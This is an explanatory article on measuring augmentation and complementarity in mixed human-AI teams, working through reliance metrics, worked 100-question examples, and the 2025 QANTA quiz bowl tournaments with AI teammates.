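# Measuring complementarity with games played by mixed human and AI teams

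## How humans and AI systems play on the same team

In a mixed team, people and AI systems work towards the same result. Several games allow such teams. In a quiz, a computer player can answer questions for the students on its team, and in chess, a player can consult a program before every move. Researchers like using games to study mixed teams because the rules are fixed, the score is public and a contest can be repeated many times with different partners.

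The score alone, however, does not show why a mixed team won, which is what researchers most want to know. The human might have won without help, the AI might have won without the human, or the win may have depended on how the two combined their efforts. To tell these cases apart, a researcher has to find out how each member would have done alone on the same task.

Suppose a person working alone answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, an AI system working alone answers 75, and the two together answer 70. This is augmentation, because the team does better than its humans would alone. Complementarity requires the team to do better than its best member, human or AI, would alone, which here means at least 76 correct answers. If the person scored 75 and the AI 60, a team score of 70 would fail both tests. The two tests differ only when the AI is the stronger member, because otherwise both compare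 the team with the human.

Some authors use the word synergy for complementarity. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) keeps the older word, complementarity, and defines it as a yes-or-no property of a team on a given task and set of cases. It also points out that the team's answer need not match what either member first proposed, so a team can in principle be right where both members were wrong.

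*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) pooled 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers on experiments in which people worked with generative AI. The combinations scored about half a standard deviation above humans alone (0.53), but about a third of a standard deviation below the better of the two members (−0.35). Augmentation is thus common, but complementarity is not the default expectation. Only 171 of the comparisons included a measurement of the AI alone, and results differed widely across experiments. AI agents also searched for the studies and extracted the data, with small checks by the researchers, so the exact figures deserve some caution. The overall pattern matches what the same three researchers found in 2024 in an almost entirely different set of studies.

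Augmentation is easier to achieve, because a person could show it just by copying every answer from a stronger AI. Complementarity requires members who fail on different questions. If the AI's 75 correct answers include all 60 questions that the person can answer, the team cannot score above 75 by choosing between their answers. If the AI misses 15 of those 60, a team that always chose correctly would score 90. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) gives a reason to expect overlap, at least in research: people and machines may draw on the same literature, datasets and conventional assumptions, in which case a second judgement adds little.

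### The four games

**Quiz bowl** is a contest in which a moderator reads academic questions to two teams, usually of students. Tournaments with mixed human and AI teams largely follow the rules published by the Academic Competition Federation (ACF). A match has 20 cycles, each beginning with a tossup, a question that any player may interrupt, or "buzz", to answer. Its clues go from hard to easy, so a player who knows more can answer sooner. A tossup on the Emancipation Proclamation in Jackson's *What Is Quizbowl?* starts with an unbuilt monument by Harriet Hosmer and mentions Abraham Lincoln only at the end. Teammates may not confer during a tossup. A correct answer earns 10 points. A wrong answer shuts the player's whole team out for the rest of the question, and the first team to interrupt with a wrong answer also loses 5 points. The team that answers the tossup correctly then receives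 a bonus, a question in three parts worth 10 points each, which teammates may discuss.

**Centaur chess** is played on the board like ordinary chess. Both sides see the whole position, and there is no element of chance. A centaur is a team in which a human consults one or more engines, programs that calculate and rate possible moves, and then chooses the move. The opponent may be another centaur, an engine or an unaided person, and the game ends in a win, a loss or a draw. The game record lists the moves but not whether they came from the human or an engine. A human who always plays the engine's first choice leaves the same record as the engine would have left alone, so a researcher who wants to credit the human has to look for moves that differ from the engine's first choice.

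**Hanabi** is a cooperative card game in which two to five players try to build five stacks of cards, one for each colour and each running from 1 to 5. They share one score, with a maximum of 25. Players can see each other's cards but not their own. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or gives a hint, which names a colour or a number and points out all the matching cards in a teammate's hand. The team starts with eight information tokens. Each hint uses one token, and each discard returns one. If a player plays a card that does not fit on its stack, the team loses one of its three lives, and the game ends when it loses the third.

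Studies score such a lost game differently. *The Convention Gap* (Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari, 2026) distinguishes partial scoring, which counts the cards already played, from strict scoring, which sets the result to zero. The *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) uses strict scoring. A pair that had placed 18 cards before its third mistake would score 18 under partial scoring and zero under strict scoring. Because Hanabi requires at least two players, researchers can't measure a member alone and have to compare a mixed pair with a pair of humans or a pair of AI systems. The game appeals to researchers partly because it limits communication. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025) notes that this restriction removes many variables that could confound an experiment.

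**Poker** adds chance. *Interactive Benchmarks* (2026) describes the rules of one variant, Texas hold'em. Each player gets two private cards, and up to five shared cards are then dealt face up: three at once, then a fourth, then a fifth. Players bet before the shared cards appear and again after each of these three deals. The pot goes to whoever can make the best five-card hand from the private and shared cards, or to the last player left if all the others fold. With two players it is a zero-sum game, meaning that one player's gain is the other's loss. Luck in the deal can let a weaker player finish well ahead even after hundreds of hands. Mixed teams are rare in poker, but the game is useful here because poker researchers have had to work out how to separate skill from luck, a problem that every short tournament shares.

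### Acting, advising and holding a seat

An AI teammate can take part in these games in three ways, which differ in what the human decides and what a researcher can record.

Humans can delegate to an AI teammate, which means letting it act for the team before anyone has seen its output. If they let it play a tossup and it buzzes, it commits them to an answer they have not heard. A researcher can see when people give that permission, when they withdraw it and how many points the team then scores, but not what the humans would have answered a few words later if the AI had stayed silent.

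An AI system can also advise the human, who sees its suggestion and decides whether to accept it. Accepting a suggestion is called adoption. Chess engines advise the human player in a centaur team this way, and AI teammates do the same on quiz bowl bonus questions. Advice is the easiest role to study question by question, because a researcher can ask the human for an answer, show the suggestion and then ask again.

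In Hanabi, the AI normally plays alongside the human, with its own cards and turns, and the human can neither overrule it nor remove it from the game. When the AI gives a hint, the human has to decide how far to rely on it, judging what the hint implies beyond its literal content and whether to risk a card on that interpretation. Each game produces a single joint score and a sequence of moves by both players.

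Designers can also mix the roles. QANTA's *Human Rules* (2026), written for a quiz bowl tournament in June 2026, let a team choose between an AI that buzzes by itself, one that the humans buzz for, and one that is not allowed to buzz at all. In the second arrangement, the human uses the AI's stated confidence to decide when to buzz, and the AI answers.

Few experiments observe the same people both delegating to AI and taking its advice, according to *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026), which cites a review of 66 studies of human and AI interaction. Their own study observed people doing both in two quiz bowl tournaments.

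### The 2025 QANTA tournaments

QANTA began as a question-answering system. According to Maryland Today's *Humans and AI Join Forces*, Jordan Boyd-Graber, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, had been entering it in matches against people since 2012, and it had beaten the *Jeopardy!* champion Ken Jennings, among others. In 2025 his group held two tournaments in which humans and AI played on the same side, one in person on June 14 and one online on June 21.

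In its call to AI builders, QANTA (2025) described the goal as a question about a human who teams up with an AI system: "how many more points will they earn together?" This question is about augmentation, as is the score the organisers announced for bonus systems, which was the change in accuracy relative to what the human would do alone. The tournament data also support the stricter comparison, because the researchers separately recorded whether the human answer, the AI answers and the team's final answer were correct.

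Gor and colleagues recruited 23 experienced players, who had competed for between one and more than seven years, with an average of 3.2. The players competed in nine teams of up to three people. The prizes were modest. QANTA's *2025 Competition Results* lists $150 for the winning human team at each event and $200 for the builder of the best AI system.

The AI teammates came from a four-week open competition held before play. Entrants submitted about 60 systems for tossups and 25 for bonuses, and the organisers paired each entrant's best tossup system with that entrant's best bonus system. Gor and colleagues mention 16 agents, but they also describe selecting the top eight pairs and analyse eight systems per tournament, so a team at either event seems to have had eight AI teammates to choose from. Some systems made a single call to a language model. Others made up to four, with separate steps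 for proposing an answer, checking it and assigning a confidence. The underlying models included GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Command-R, all released in 2024 or the first half of 2025. The agents' accuracy on the tournament's questions ranged from 30 to 80 per cent. Any conclusion about whether the humans or the AI were stronger applies to systems of that period and to questions that the organisers had commissioned to be hard for both.

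Each team played with two AI teammates at a time. Teams drafted them before each round, with the lowest-scoring team picking first. At the online event and in the play-offs, they drafted before each game instead. At first, teams knew the AIs only by nicknames such as "RodeRunner" and "Magicarp", but later they could use what they had seen in earlier games. Because the AI teammates changed, a team's win record reflects the combined effect of its human players' knowledge, the quality of their AI partners and their skill in choosing them.

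There were 24 games, each with 20 tossups and 20 bonuses. Each cycle began with the moderator reading a tossup, and any human or AI player on either team could buzz. A correct answer earned the team 10 points and the chance to play the bonus. If a player interrupted with a wrong answer, the team lost 5 points and none of its members, human or AI, could answer that tossup. The opponents could then earn up to 40 points from the tossup and its three-part bonus. Between cycles, a team could mute an AI teammate, which then could not buzz for the rest of the game but still gave advice on bonuses.

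On each part of a bonus, the humans first conferred and gave an answer. This answer did not count towards the score, and the moderator did not tell them whether it was right. Then they saw a guess from each of their two AI teammates, with a confidence figure and a short explanation. They could keep their answer, take one of the AI guesses or give a new one, and this final answer was worth 10 points if correct. One part asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. The humans first answered nitrogen. RodeRunner guessed carbon with 93 per cent confidence, after an arithmetic error, and Magicarp guessed nitrogen with 87 per cent. The humans kept their answer and scored the 10 points.

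Gor and colleagues report 387 delegation decisions and 1,440 adoption decisions from these games. The 387 figure counts responses to tossups, but the teams made only about 150 actual decisions to mute. The 1,440 figure equals 24 games times 20 bonuses times three parts, which would be the total if every bonus had been played in every game, but under the rules a bonus follows only a correct tossup. The decisions are also not independent, because they come from nine teams and the 24 games drew on a shared set of 140 tossups and 420 bonus parts.

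## Calculating complementarity and reliance from results

From the answers recorded on bonus questions at the 2025 tournaments, a researcher can compare the team's score with what its members would have scored alone. A researcher can also count how often the humans switched to a right AI answer or kept their own when the AI was wrong. A team whose humans rely on the AI sensibly can still fail to outscore the AI, as an example with 100 questions shows.

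### Gains over the solo scores

Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026), in *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, a survey of recent chess research, write augmentation and complementarity as differences between scores. Let P(H) be the human's score alone, P(A) the AI's score alone, and P(H+A) the score of the two together. Then:

Augmentation gain = P(H+A) − P(H)

Complementarity gain = P(H+A) − max{P(H), P(A)}

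Here "max" means the larger of the two solo scores. A team achieves augmentation or complementarity if the corresponding gain is above zero. P can be the number of right answers, points or any other measure on which higher is better, as long as all three scores come from the same task.

All three scores are necessary. A researcher who never tests the AI alone can show augmentation at most. Ciancarini and Pareschi point out that for some outcomes the AI can't be tested alone. For example, if a chess player studies with an engine to improve, it makes no sense to ask how much the engine would have learned without the player.

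Leaving out the human's solo score causes a different problem, because a team can then count as complementary even when the human would have done better alone. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) studies decisions in which people see the AI's recommendation from the start, so there is no record of what they would have decided without it. It defines complementarity as doing better than the AI alone. Suppose the AI alone would get 60 questions right, the human alone 80, and the team 75. The team passes this test by 15 questions but gets 5 fewer right than the human would alone. Most other authors compare the team with both the human alone and the AI alone. *Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration* (Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues, 2024) uses this comparison under the name "complementary team performance".

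### Two rates of reliance

*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) introduced a widely used way to score appropriate reliance. The person answers each question both before and after seeing the AI's advice. Two rates are then calculated, using only the questions on which the person's first answer was right and the AI's advice was wrong, or the reverse.

Relative AI reliance = questions on which the human was wrong, the AI was right and the human switched to the AI's answer ÷ all questions on which the human was wrong and the AI was right

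Relative self-reliance = questions on which the human was right, the AI was wrong and the human kept the right answer ÷ all questions on which the human was right and the AI was wrong

Both rates run from 0 to 1. Under-reliance is 1 minus relative AI reliance, and over-reliance is 1 minus relative self-reliance. A researcher has to report both rates, because a person who always follows the AI scores 1 on relative AI reliance and 0 on relative self-reliance. A less extreme trade-off occurred in the experiment in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), where explanations that included examples raised relative AI reliance and lowered relative self-reliance.

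Schemmer and colleagues exclude the questions on which the human and the AI agreed, because a shared answer doesn't show whether the person relied on the AI or on their own knowledge. They also exclude cases in which both were wrong at first and the person then found the right answer. They regard these as collaboration, which may well help the team but is weak evidence of reliance. This could easily happen in quiz bowl, where a wrong guess from the AI might remind a player of the right name.

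An older approach ignores the first answer and counts how often people end up agreeing with right advice and how often they end up rejecting wrong advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments, of which ten used this older approach and ten followed Schemmer and colleagues. The choice of approach affects the results considerably, as the example will show.

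### An example with 100 questions

Suppose a human alone gets 60 of 100 questions right, an AI alone gets 70 right, and both are right on 45. Then only the human is right on 15 questions, only the AI is right on 25, and neither is right on 15. A hypothetical oracle that always chose the right answer when either gave it would score 85.

Now the human sees the AI's answers and makes the final choice. We assume the team is right whenever both members were right, and wrong whenever both were wrong. On the 15 questions that only the human got right, the human keeps the right answer 12 times. On the 25 that only the AI got right, the human switches to the AI's answer 17 times. The team scores 45 + 12 + 17 = 74, which is 14 more than the human alone and 4 more than the AI alone. Relative self-reliance is 12/15, or 80 per cent, and relative AI reliance is 17/25, or 68 per cent.

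The older approach would make the human look better at taking good advice. The AI was right on 70 questions, and the human ended up with its answer on 62 of them, or 89 per cent. But the human already had the answer on 45 of those 62.

You can't tell from a score of 74 how the human relied on the AI. A human who adopted all 25 of the AI's right answers but kept only 4 of their own 15 would also reach 74, and so would one who kept all 15 and adopted 14. Schoeffer and colleagues therefore want researchers to report reliance separately from accuracy. Two interface changes might raise accuracy by the same amount even though one makes people override the AI more often and the other makes them override it less.

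Suppose next that the same human gets a much better AI, which alone would answer 92 questions right, including 57 of the human's 60. The human treats it exactly as before, keeping 80 per cent of the right answers that the AI lacks and adopting 68 per cent of the right answers that only the AI has. The team's score is now 57 + 2.4 + 23.8, or about 83. (The fractions are averages over many such sets of questions.)

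| | Weaker AI | Stronger AI |
|---|---|---|
| Human alone | 60 | 60 |
| AI alone | 70 | 92 |
| Both right | 45 | 57 |
| Only the human right | 15 | 3 |
| Only the AI right | 25 | 35 |
| Neither right | 15 | 5 |
| Oracle | 85 | 95 |
| Relative self-reliance | 80% | 80% |
| Relative AI reliance | 68% | 68% |
| Team | 74 | 83.2 |
| Augmentation gain | +14 | +23.2 |
| Complementarity gain | +4 | −8.8 |

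The human relies on both AIs equally well by these measures, and the team gains more from the stronger one. Yet the team with the weaker AI achieves complementarity and the team with the stronger AI does not. The reason is that the rates ignore how many questions of each kind there are. Compared with the AI alone, the team gains a point whenever the human keeps a right answer that the AI lacked, and loses a point whenever the human refuses a right answer from the AI:

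Team − AI alone = (relative self-reliance × questions only the human gets right) − ((1 − relative AI reliance) × questions only the AI gets right)

With the weaker AI this is 12 − 8 = 4, and with the stronger AI it is 2.4 − 11.2 = −8.8. At these two rates, the team beats the AI only if the number of questions that only the human can answer is more than 0.4 times the number that only the AI can answer. This ratio is 0.6 with the weaker AI and less than 0.1 with the stronger one. Even if the human kept all three of the correct answers that the stronger AI lacked, they would have to adopt at least 33 of the 35 that only the AI had for the team to beat it. Ciancarini and Pareschi call a human in this position an "asymmetric error channel", meaning someone with few chances to improve on the AI's choices and many to spoil them.

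The example holds the human's behaviour fixed to isolate the arithmetic. Real people may well adjust to a better AI, and Schoeffer and colleagues cite evidence that people tend to rely too much on highly accurate systems and too little on weaker ones. A stronger AI also makes relative self-reliance harder to measure. With only three questions in the denominator, one answer changes the rate by 33 percentage points, so a tournament would need many questions to give a meaningful rate for any one team.

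*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) finds a similar turning point in a mathematical model of estimates. People in the model combine their own information with the AI's but neglect the correlation between the two. Once the AI is precise enough, its estimates alone have a smaller expected error than the team's. If the neglect is serious, an imprecise AI also makes people's estimates worse than they would be without it. Complementarity then exists only when the AI is precise enough to help but not so precise that it should replace the human. If the neglect is bad enough, no such range exists.

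The possible gain depends on how far the members' right answers overlap, as well as on their solo scores. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) likewise treats the correlation between the members' errors as something a decision-maker has to allow for, because accuracy alone does not guarantee that a team will gain.

### Following the AI too often, or on the wrong questions

Researchers calculate relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance by judging every choice with hindsight. If an AI is right 95 per cent of the time on a certain kind of question, a player who knows little about the subject is sensible to follow it, but when the AI is wrong and the player's hunch was right, following it still counts as over-reliance. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) identifies a further problem. In experiments where the team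 beat its human but not its AI, researchers who counted errors question by question have found that most of the loss came from accepting wrong advice. This suggests that the human followed the AI too much, although the team's result would naturally be read as a sign of following it too little.

Their solution is to compare the human with an imaginary rational decision-maker, who sees the question and both answers, knows how likely each answer is to be right given that information, and picks the one with the higher expected score. The comparison uses four scores:

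- The baseline is the better of the two solo scores.
- The benchmark is what the rational decision-maker would score on average.
- The constrained benchmark is what the rational decision-maker would score if they had to follow the AI exactly as often as the real human did. (Guo and colleagues call it the "mis-reliant rational benchmark".)
- The last is the team's actual score.

"As often" refers to the reliance level, the share of disagreements in which the decision-maker goes with the AI. Guo and colleagues say that people over-rely when their reliance level is above the rational one and under-rely when it is below. They use these words for the overall rate, while Schemmer and colleagues apply them question by question. When people answer before seeing the advice, the reliance level is the same as the "switch fraction" in *Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026).

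The distance between the benchmark and the team's score then splits into two parts:

Reliance loss = (benchmark − constrained benchmark) ÷ (benchmark − baseline)

Discrimination loss = (constrained benchmark − team score) ÷ (benchmark − baseline)

Reliance loss is the number of points the team loses by following the AI too often or too rarely. Discrimination loss is the number it loses by following the AI on the wrong questions. Dividing each loss by the gap between baseline and benchmark gives it as a share of what the team could have gained by combining its members. Measuring in points also avoids reporting a reliance problem where there is none. If the human and the AI are equally likely to be right on every question, how often the human follows the AI makes no difference, so the reliance loss is zero.

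The same split works for the 100-question example if both members give the same answer whenever both are wrong, and if the oracle's score is the benchmark. The human and the weaker AI disagree on 40 questions. The human follows the AI on 20 of them, rightly on 17 and wrongly on 3, while the oracle would follow it on 25. A perfect judge who could follow the AI only 20 times would do so on 20 questions that the AI gets right. The human's answers would stand on the other 20, and 15 of those are right, for a total of 45 + 20 + 15 = 80. The team is 11 points short of the oracle's 85. It loses 5 of these by following the AI too rarely and 6 by following it on the wrong questions. The reliance loss is therefore 0.33 and the discrimination loss is 0.40, as shares of the 15 points between the baseline of 70 and the oracle's score.

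With the stronger AI, the human follows it on an average of 24.4 of the 38 disagreements, while the oracle would follow it on 35. A perfect judge who could follow the AI on only 24.4 disagreements would score 84.4. The team falls 11.8 points short of the oracle, and 10.6 of those points are lost by following the AI too rarely. The two teams therefore need different remedies, even though they have the same pair of reliance rates. A coach could help the team with the weaker AI both by getting the human to follow it more often and by teaching them to recognise its mistakes. With the stronger AI, nearly all the benefit would come from following it more often.

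The oracle is a very high benchmark, since no rational person could know the right answer to every disputed question. Suppose the human can see only whether the weaker AI's confidence is high or low. On the 40 disagreements, it is high 22 times, and the AI is right on 19 of those. It is low 18 times, and the AI is right on 6 of those and the human on 12. The best policy is to follow the AI when its confidence is high and otherwise keep the human's answer, which gives 45 + 19 + 12 = 76. Against this benchmark, a team that scores 74 has gained 4 of the 6 points available.

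Guo and colleagues face the same difficulty when they estimate the benchmark from data in which every question is different. Their upper estimate treats the outcome of each question as knowable in advance, which makes it equivalent to the oracle. Their lower estimate groups similar questions and finds the best policy for each group. They reanalysed three published experiments, mainly with the upper estimate, and checked the conclusions with the lower one. In one experiment, which used questions from a law school admission test, people followed the AI too often but lost little by doing so. Most of their loss came from following it on the wrong questions.

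### Can a team gain by choosing between two answers?

Guo and colleagues' rational decision-maker can only choose between the human's answer and the AI's. Ferrario (2026) proves in *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* that no team limited to this choice can achieve complementarity, however well it chooses. This result appears to rule out the team that scored 74 when its better member scored 70.

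The conflict arises because the two definitions average losses and take the smaller one in different orders. Each wrong answer has a loss of 1 and each right answer a loss of 0. The usual definition, which *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* also uses, averages each member's losses over all the questions and then takes the smaller average. With the weaker AI, the human's average loss is 0.40, the AI's is 0.30 and the team's is 0.26, so the team is ahead by 0.04. Ferrario instead takes the smaller loss on each question and then averages these. The smaller loss is 1 only on the 15 questions that both members get wrong, so the average to beat is 0.15, and the team falls short by 0.11.

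Ferrario's standard is therefore the oracle. If the team always gives one of its members' answers, its loss on each question is at least the smaller of their two losses, so its average loss is at least the average of those smaller losses. In the example, a perfect chooser would score 85 and beat the better member by 15 points under the usual definition, but would get zero under Ferrario's. Ferrario describes a similar case as optimal selection among the available predictions, without any improvement beyond them.

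A chooser can win on average because the members are strong on different questions, and Ferrario accepts that both standards are legitimate. He prefers the case-by-case one where individual errors matter, as in medical diagnosis. For a quiz or a chess tournament, the usual definition seems the better fit, because the score is a total and the practical alternative is to let one member play throughout. The theorem is still a useful reminder that choosing alone cannot beat the oracle, because that takes answers that neither member had. In the example, the team gets 11 questions wrong that one of its members had right, so it would have to solve at least 12 of the 15 that both got wrong. Beating the oracle is easier with numerical estimates, because two people who guess 8 and 12 when the truth is 10 can take the average, while a quiz team cannot average two names.

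### When appropriate reliance leads to a gain

If a team can gain by choosing well, the next step is to say how well it has to choose. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, give exact conditions for yes-or-no judgements. They begin with teams that satisfy "agreement", meaning that when the human and the AI give the same answer, the team gives it too. Such a team achieves complementarity if, and only if, it meets two further conditions:

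- Human correction: when the team sides with the human against the AI, the human is right more often than not.
- Algorithmic correction: when the team sides with the AI against the human, the AI is right more often than not.

If the AI is the stronger member, human correction alone determines whether the team achieves complementarity. If the human is stronger, algorithmic correction does. In the example, the team with the weaker AI sides with the human rightly on 12 questions and wrongly on 8, so it achieves complementarity. The team with the stronger AI sides with the human rightly on 2.4 questions and wrongly on 11.2, so it fails. The same failure occurred in four of the seven clinical datasets that Campagner and colleagues examined, all with an AI that was more accurate than the clinicians.

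They also give a version for teams that sometimes depart from a shared answer. Such a team may find a right answer after both members were wrong, or abandon one that both had right. To beat the AI, the number of times the team rightly sides with the human, minus the number of times it wrongly does so, must exceed the number of shared right answers it abandons minus the number of new right answers it finds. A matching condition applies to beating the human. Both conditions only count right and wrong answers, so they hold for quiz questions as well as yes-or-no judgements. With the weaker AI, the team would lose its whole advantage by abandoning four shared right answers. With the stronger AI, new right answers could not make up the team's shortfall, because even solving all five questions that both members got wrong would bring it to only about 88.

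Campagner and colleagues define appropriate reliance as adopting right AI answers more often than refusing them, and refusing wrong ones more often than adopting them. This means that both of Schemmer's rates must be above 50 per cent. The human in the example meets this standard with either AI, so appropriate reliance in this sense is not enough for complementarity.

Their theorem lists eight additional conditions, any one of which is supposed to close the gap for a team that satisfies agreement, but only six do. One of these six applies when the AI is the stronger member and the human makes more over-reliance errors than under-reliance errors. The human keeps more right answers than they give up, and gives up more right answers than the number of right AI answers they refuse. The answers kept therefore outnumber the answers refused, which is human correction, and a team with a stronger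 AI needs nothing more.

As printed, the other two conditions do not guarantee complementarity. One requires more errors of under-reliance than of over-reliance, and more right answers adopted from the AI than kept against it. The team with the weaker AI satisfies this condition, with 8 errors against 3 and 17 answers against 12, and achieves complementarity. The team with the stronger AI also satisfies it, with 11.2 against 0.6 and 23.8 against 2.4, but scores about 83 where the AI alone would score 92. The remaining condition reverses both comparisons and fails in the same way when the human is much stronger than the AI. Under these two conditions, however, a team that satisfies agreement and achieves complementarity must also have relied on the AI appropriately.

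Schemmer and colleagues use their two rates to measure how appropriate the reliance is, but say that people have achieved appropriate reliance only if the team outscores both members. By that definition, the human in the example relies appropriately on the weaker AI and inappropriately on the stronger one, despite treating both in exactly the same way. A reader told that players in a game "relied appropriately" on an AI therefore has to check whether the phrase describes the players' choices or the team's score.

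## Choosing questions on which humans and AI fail differently

A team that chooses between its members' answers can gain only where their errors differ, and how often they differ can't be calculated from their solo scores. In the earlier pair, the human answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and the AI answers 70. If the team always chose a correct answer when either member had one, it would score between 70, if the human missed every question the AI missed, and 100, if they never missed the same question. If their errors were unrelated, the human would miss 40 per cent of the 30 questions that the AI missed, which is 12, and the team would score 88. The choice of questions therefore limits how much the team can gain.

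Bansal, Wu and colleagues observed this effect on three tasks in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021). Online workers judged whether beer reviews were positive or negative, did the same for book reviews, or answered logic questions like those in law school admission tests. The researchers picked items on which the AI alone was about as accurate as people. It scored 84 per cent on both kinds of review and 65 per cent on the logic questions. On all three tasks, workers who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence were more accurate than either the AI alone or unassisted workers, but the gains over unassisted workers varied widely. Accuracy rose by a fifth on the logic questions, from 82 to 89 per cent on the beer reviews, and by only about 2 per cent on the book reviews.

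Bansal and colleagues attribute the small gain on book reviews to overlapping errors. Few of the reviews were hard for people and easy for the AI, although most people correctly judged most of the reviews that the AI got wrong. Overlap may not be the whole explanation, because the book-review and logic tasks differed in other ways. Participants also differed in how much they used the AI. Among those whose comments the researchers analysed, 30 per cent of the people judging book reviews had mostly ignored it, against 11 per cent of those answering logic questions. But the people judging reviews may have ignored the AI because it was seldom right when they were wrong.

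### Where human and machine skills diverge

To reduce the overlap, a designer has to know which kinds of question separate people from machines. Gor, Daumé and colleagues (2024), in *Do great minds think alike?*, built a statistical model called CAIMIRA to find out. It extends item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates people's skill and the difficulty of questions from a record of right and wrong answers. In the simplest version, each player has a single skill score, so a player with the better chance on one question has the better chance on all of them. That version cannot represent teammates with different strengths. CAIMIRA instead gives each player several skill scores and each question several difficulty scores. Each question also has weights, adding up to 1, for how much each skill matters:

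Probability of a right answer = σ(sum over all skills of weight × (player's skill − question's difficulty))

The function σ turns the sum into a probability. A sum of zero gives 50 per cent, and a larger sum gives more. Suppose there are two skills, interpreting indirect clues and recalling events. The human scores 2 on interpretation and 0 on recall, and the AI scores the reverse. A question has a difficulty of 1 for interpretation and 0 for recall. If interpretation has a weight of 0.75 and recall 0.25, the human has a 68 per cent chance of answering correctly and the AI 44 per cent. If the weights are swapped, the human has a 56 per cent chance and the AI 78 per cent.

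CAIMIRA estimates the weights and difficulties from the text of the question, its answer and a summary of the answer's Wikipedia page. A designer could therefore use it to screen questions that nobody has played yet.

The researchers fitted the model to answers from 155 players on Protobowl, a quiz practice site, and about 70 AI systems. They turned each question into several items, the first with one clue, the second with two, and so on, for a total of 3,042 items. They used five skills because adding more did not improve the predictions, and they named each skill by examining the questions that gave it a high weight. People did best at "abductive recall", where the clues describe a story or character without naming anyone. Large language models often did better than people on history and events, for example when asked who died from a crossbow bolt while besieging a particular castle. Both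 did well on scientific facts. The other two skills concerned well-known cultural figures and questions with complicated sentences.

The human lead in abductive recall may be smaller than it looks. Most players had answered only a few dozen questions, so the researchers combined many players into groups of up to 15 that answered by majority. GPT-4 Turbo, one of the strongest models in the study, matched individual players on complex questions of this type. But the questions had been public since 2011, so some models may have been trained on them.

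Teammates who fail on different questions still have to work out whom to believe on each one, which is easier if both are well calibrated. *GRACE* (Sung, Fleisig and colleagues, 2025) compared the calibration of people and AI at QANTA's 2024 tournaments, where they still played against each other. Seventeen human teams and three language models played 93 matches on 243 new tossups. Tossups test calibration because a player who buzzes too early risks a penalty and one who waits too long may lose the question to the other side.

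Match records do not show how often players had the right answer but did not buzz, so the researchers also asked 15 people to write down a guess after every clue and say whether they would buzz. On most questions, these people buzzed on more than half of their correct guesses, while the models buzzed on less than 45 per cent of theirs. The models were also more likely to buzz on a wrong guess. Most people were less accurate than the best models until late in the question, but they were better at judging when they were right.

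The study's own measure, CalScore, counts a model's confidence in its favour when its guess is right and against it when the guess is wrong. CalScore gives more weight to clues that come before most human teams have answered correctly, because people are then least able to recognise a confident mistake. However, good calibration did not guarantee a win. QANTA's *2024 Human vs. Computer Competition* lists 14 wins for GPT-4o in 18 games against human teams, 9 in 18 for GPT-4 and 3 in 20 for the much smaller Mistral model.

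The way people wrote the questions probably exaggerated the difference in calibration. The writers could see an older model's guesses and confidence (GPT-3.5), and their instructions encouraged them to write clues that led it to a confident wrong guess. Such questions may well make related models look overconfident too. The comparison therefore does not show how well calibrated the models would be on ordinary questions.

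### Writing questions that AI gets wrong

This method is known as adversarial question writing. *Trick Me If You Can* (2018) introduced it to quiz bowl and found the resulting questions about as easy for people as regular ones. The writer drafts a question in an interface that displays the AI's current guess and, according to QANTA's *Adversarial Writing of Quiz Bowl Questions*, highlights the words that informed it. The writer then rewords the clues and tries again. In 2024, writers aimed for a tossup that GPT-3.5 would get wrong until at least the second-last sentence but most people could answer by the end. One draft, with the answer "three", referred to the number of characters in the name of a Chinese classic. GPT-3.5 answered correctly, so an editor reworded the opening until the model failed.

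AI systems often fail by answering with something the clue brings to mind. One 2024 tossup on the novelist Alice Walker mentioned her trip to Eatonville to write about a local author, Zora Neale Hurston. GPT-4 answered Hurston, while human players answered Walker. In 2025, a tossup began by describing a large-headed man in a colourful top hat. An AI teammate buzzed with "Willy Wonka" at 90 per cent confidence, but the answer was Christ.

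An AI can also miss a question because the question is badly written. "What is a capital of Georgia?" has two defensible answers, Atlanta and Tbilisi. *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?* (Sung, Gor and colleagues, 2024) proposes a score that separates such questions from well-written ones that are harder for AI than for people. The score is based on the gap between skilled people's and skilled models' chances of answering correctly. It shrinks if the skilled people's chances vary widely, which may indicate ambiguity, and grows if the question distinguishes well between strong and weak players. Calculating the score requires answers from people, so a writer cannot establish that a question is adversarial from an AI's failure alone. The score also has to be updated, because a set of questions that was strongly adversarial in 2020 was much less so by 2024.

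For the 2025 tournaments, the organisers grouped the questions into packets, one per game. Each packet had a theme on which either AI or people were known to be weak, such as music, spatial reasoning, wordplay or the order of events in time. The organisers asked writers for bonuses on which the model would average 15 of the 30 points, so the AI's solo score was partly a design choice. Gor and colleagues wanted bonuses that neither side could easily answer alone but on which each could make up for the other's weaknesses. After the tournaments, they sorted the bonus questions by the average accuracy of the humans and of the AI systems:

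| Category | Rule | Share of bonus questions |
|---|---|---|
| Harder for humans | AI accuracy more than 20 points higher | 45% |
| Balanced | All remaining questions | 26% |
| Hard for both | Both below 40% accuracy | 18% |
| Harder for AI | Human accuracy more than 20 points higher | 11% |

Although the writers tried to stump AI, people had a clear advantage on only one question in nine. This figure is based on averages, so a team whose AI was the stronger member could also gain on other questions, where its human might be right and its AI wrong. But with this mix of questions, people had many more chances to benefit from good advice than to correct bad advice.

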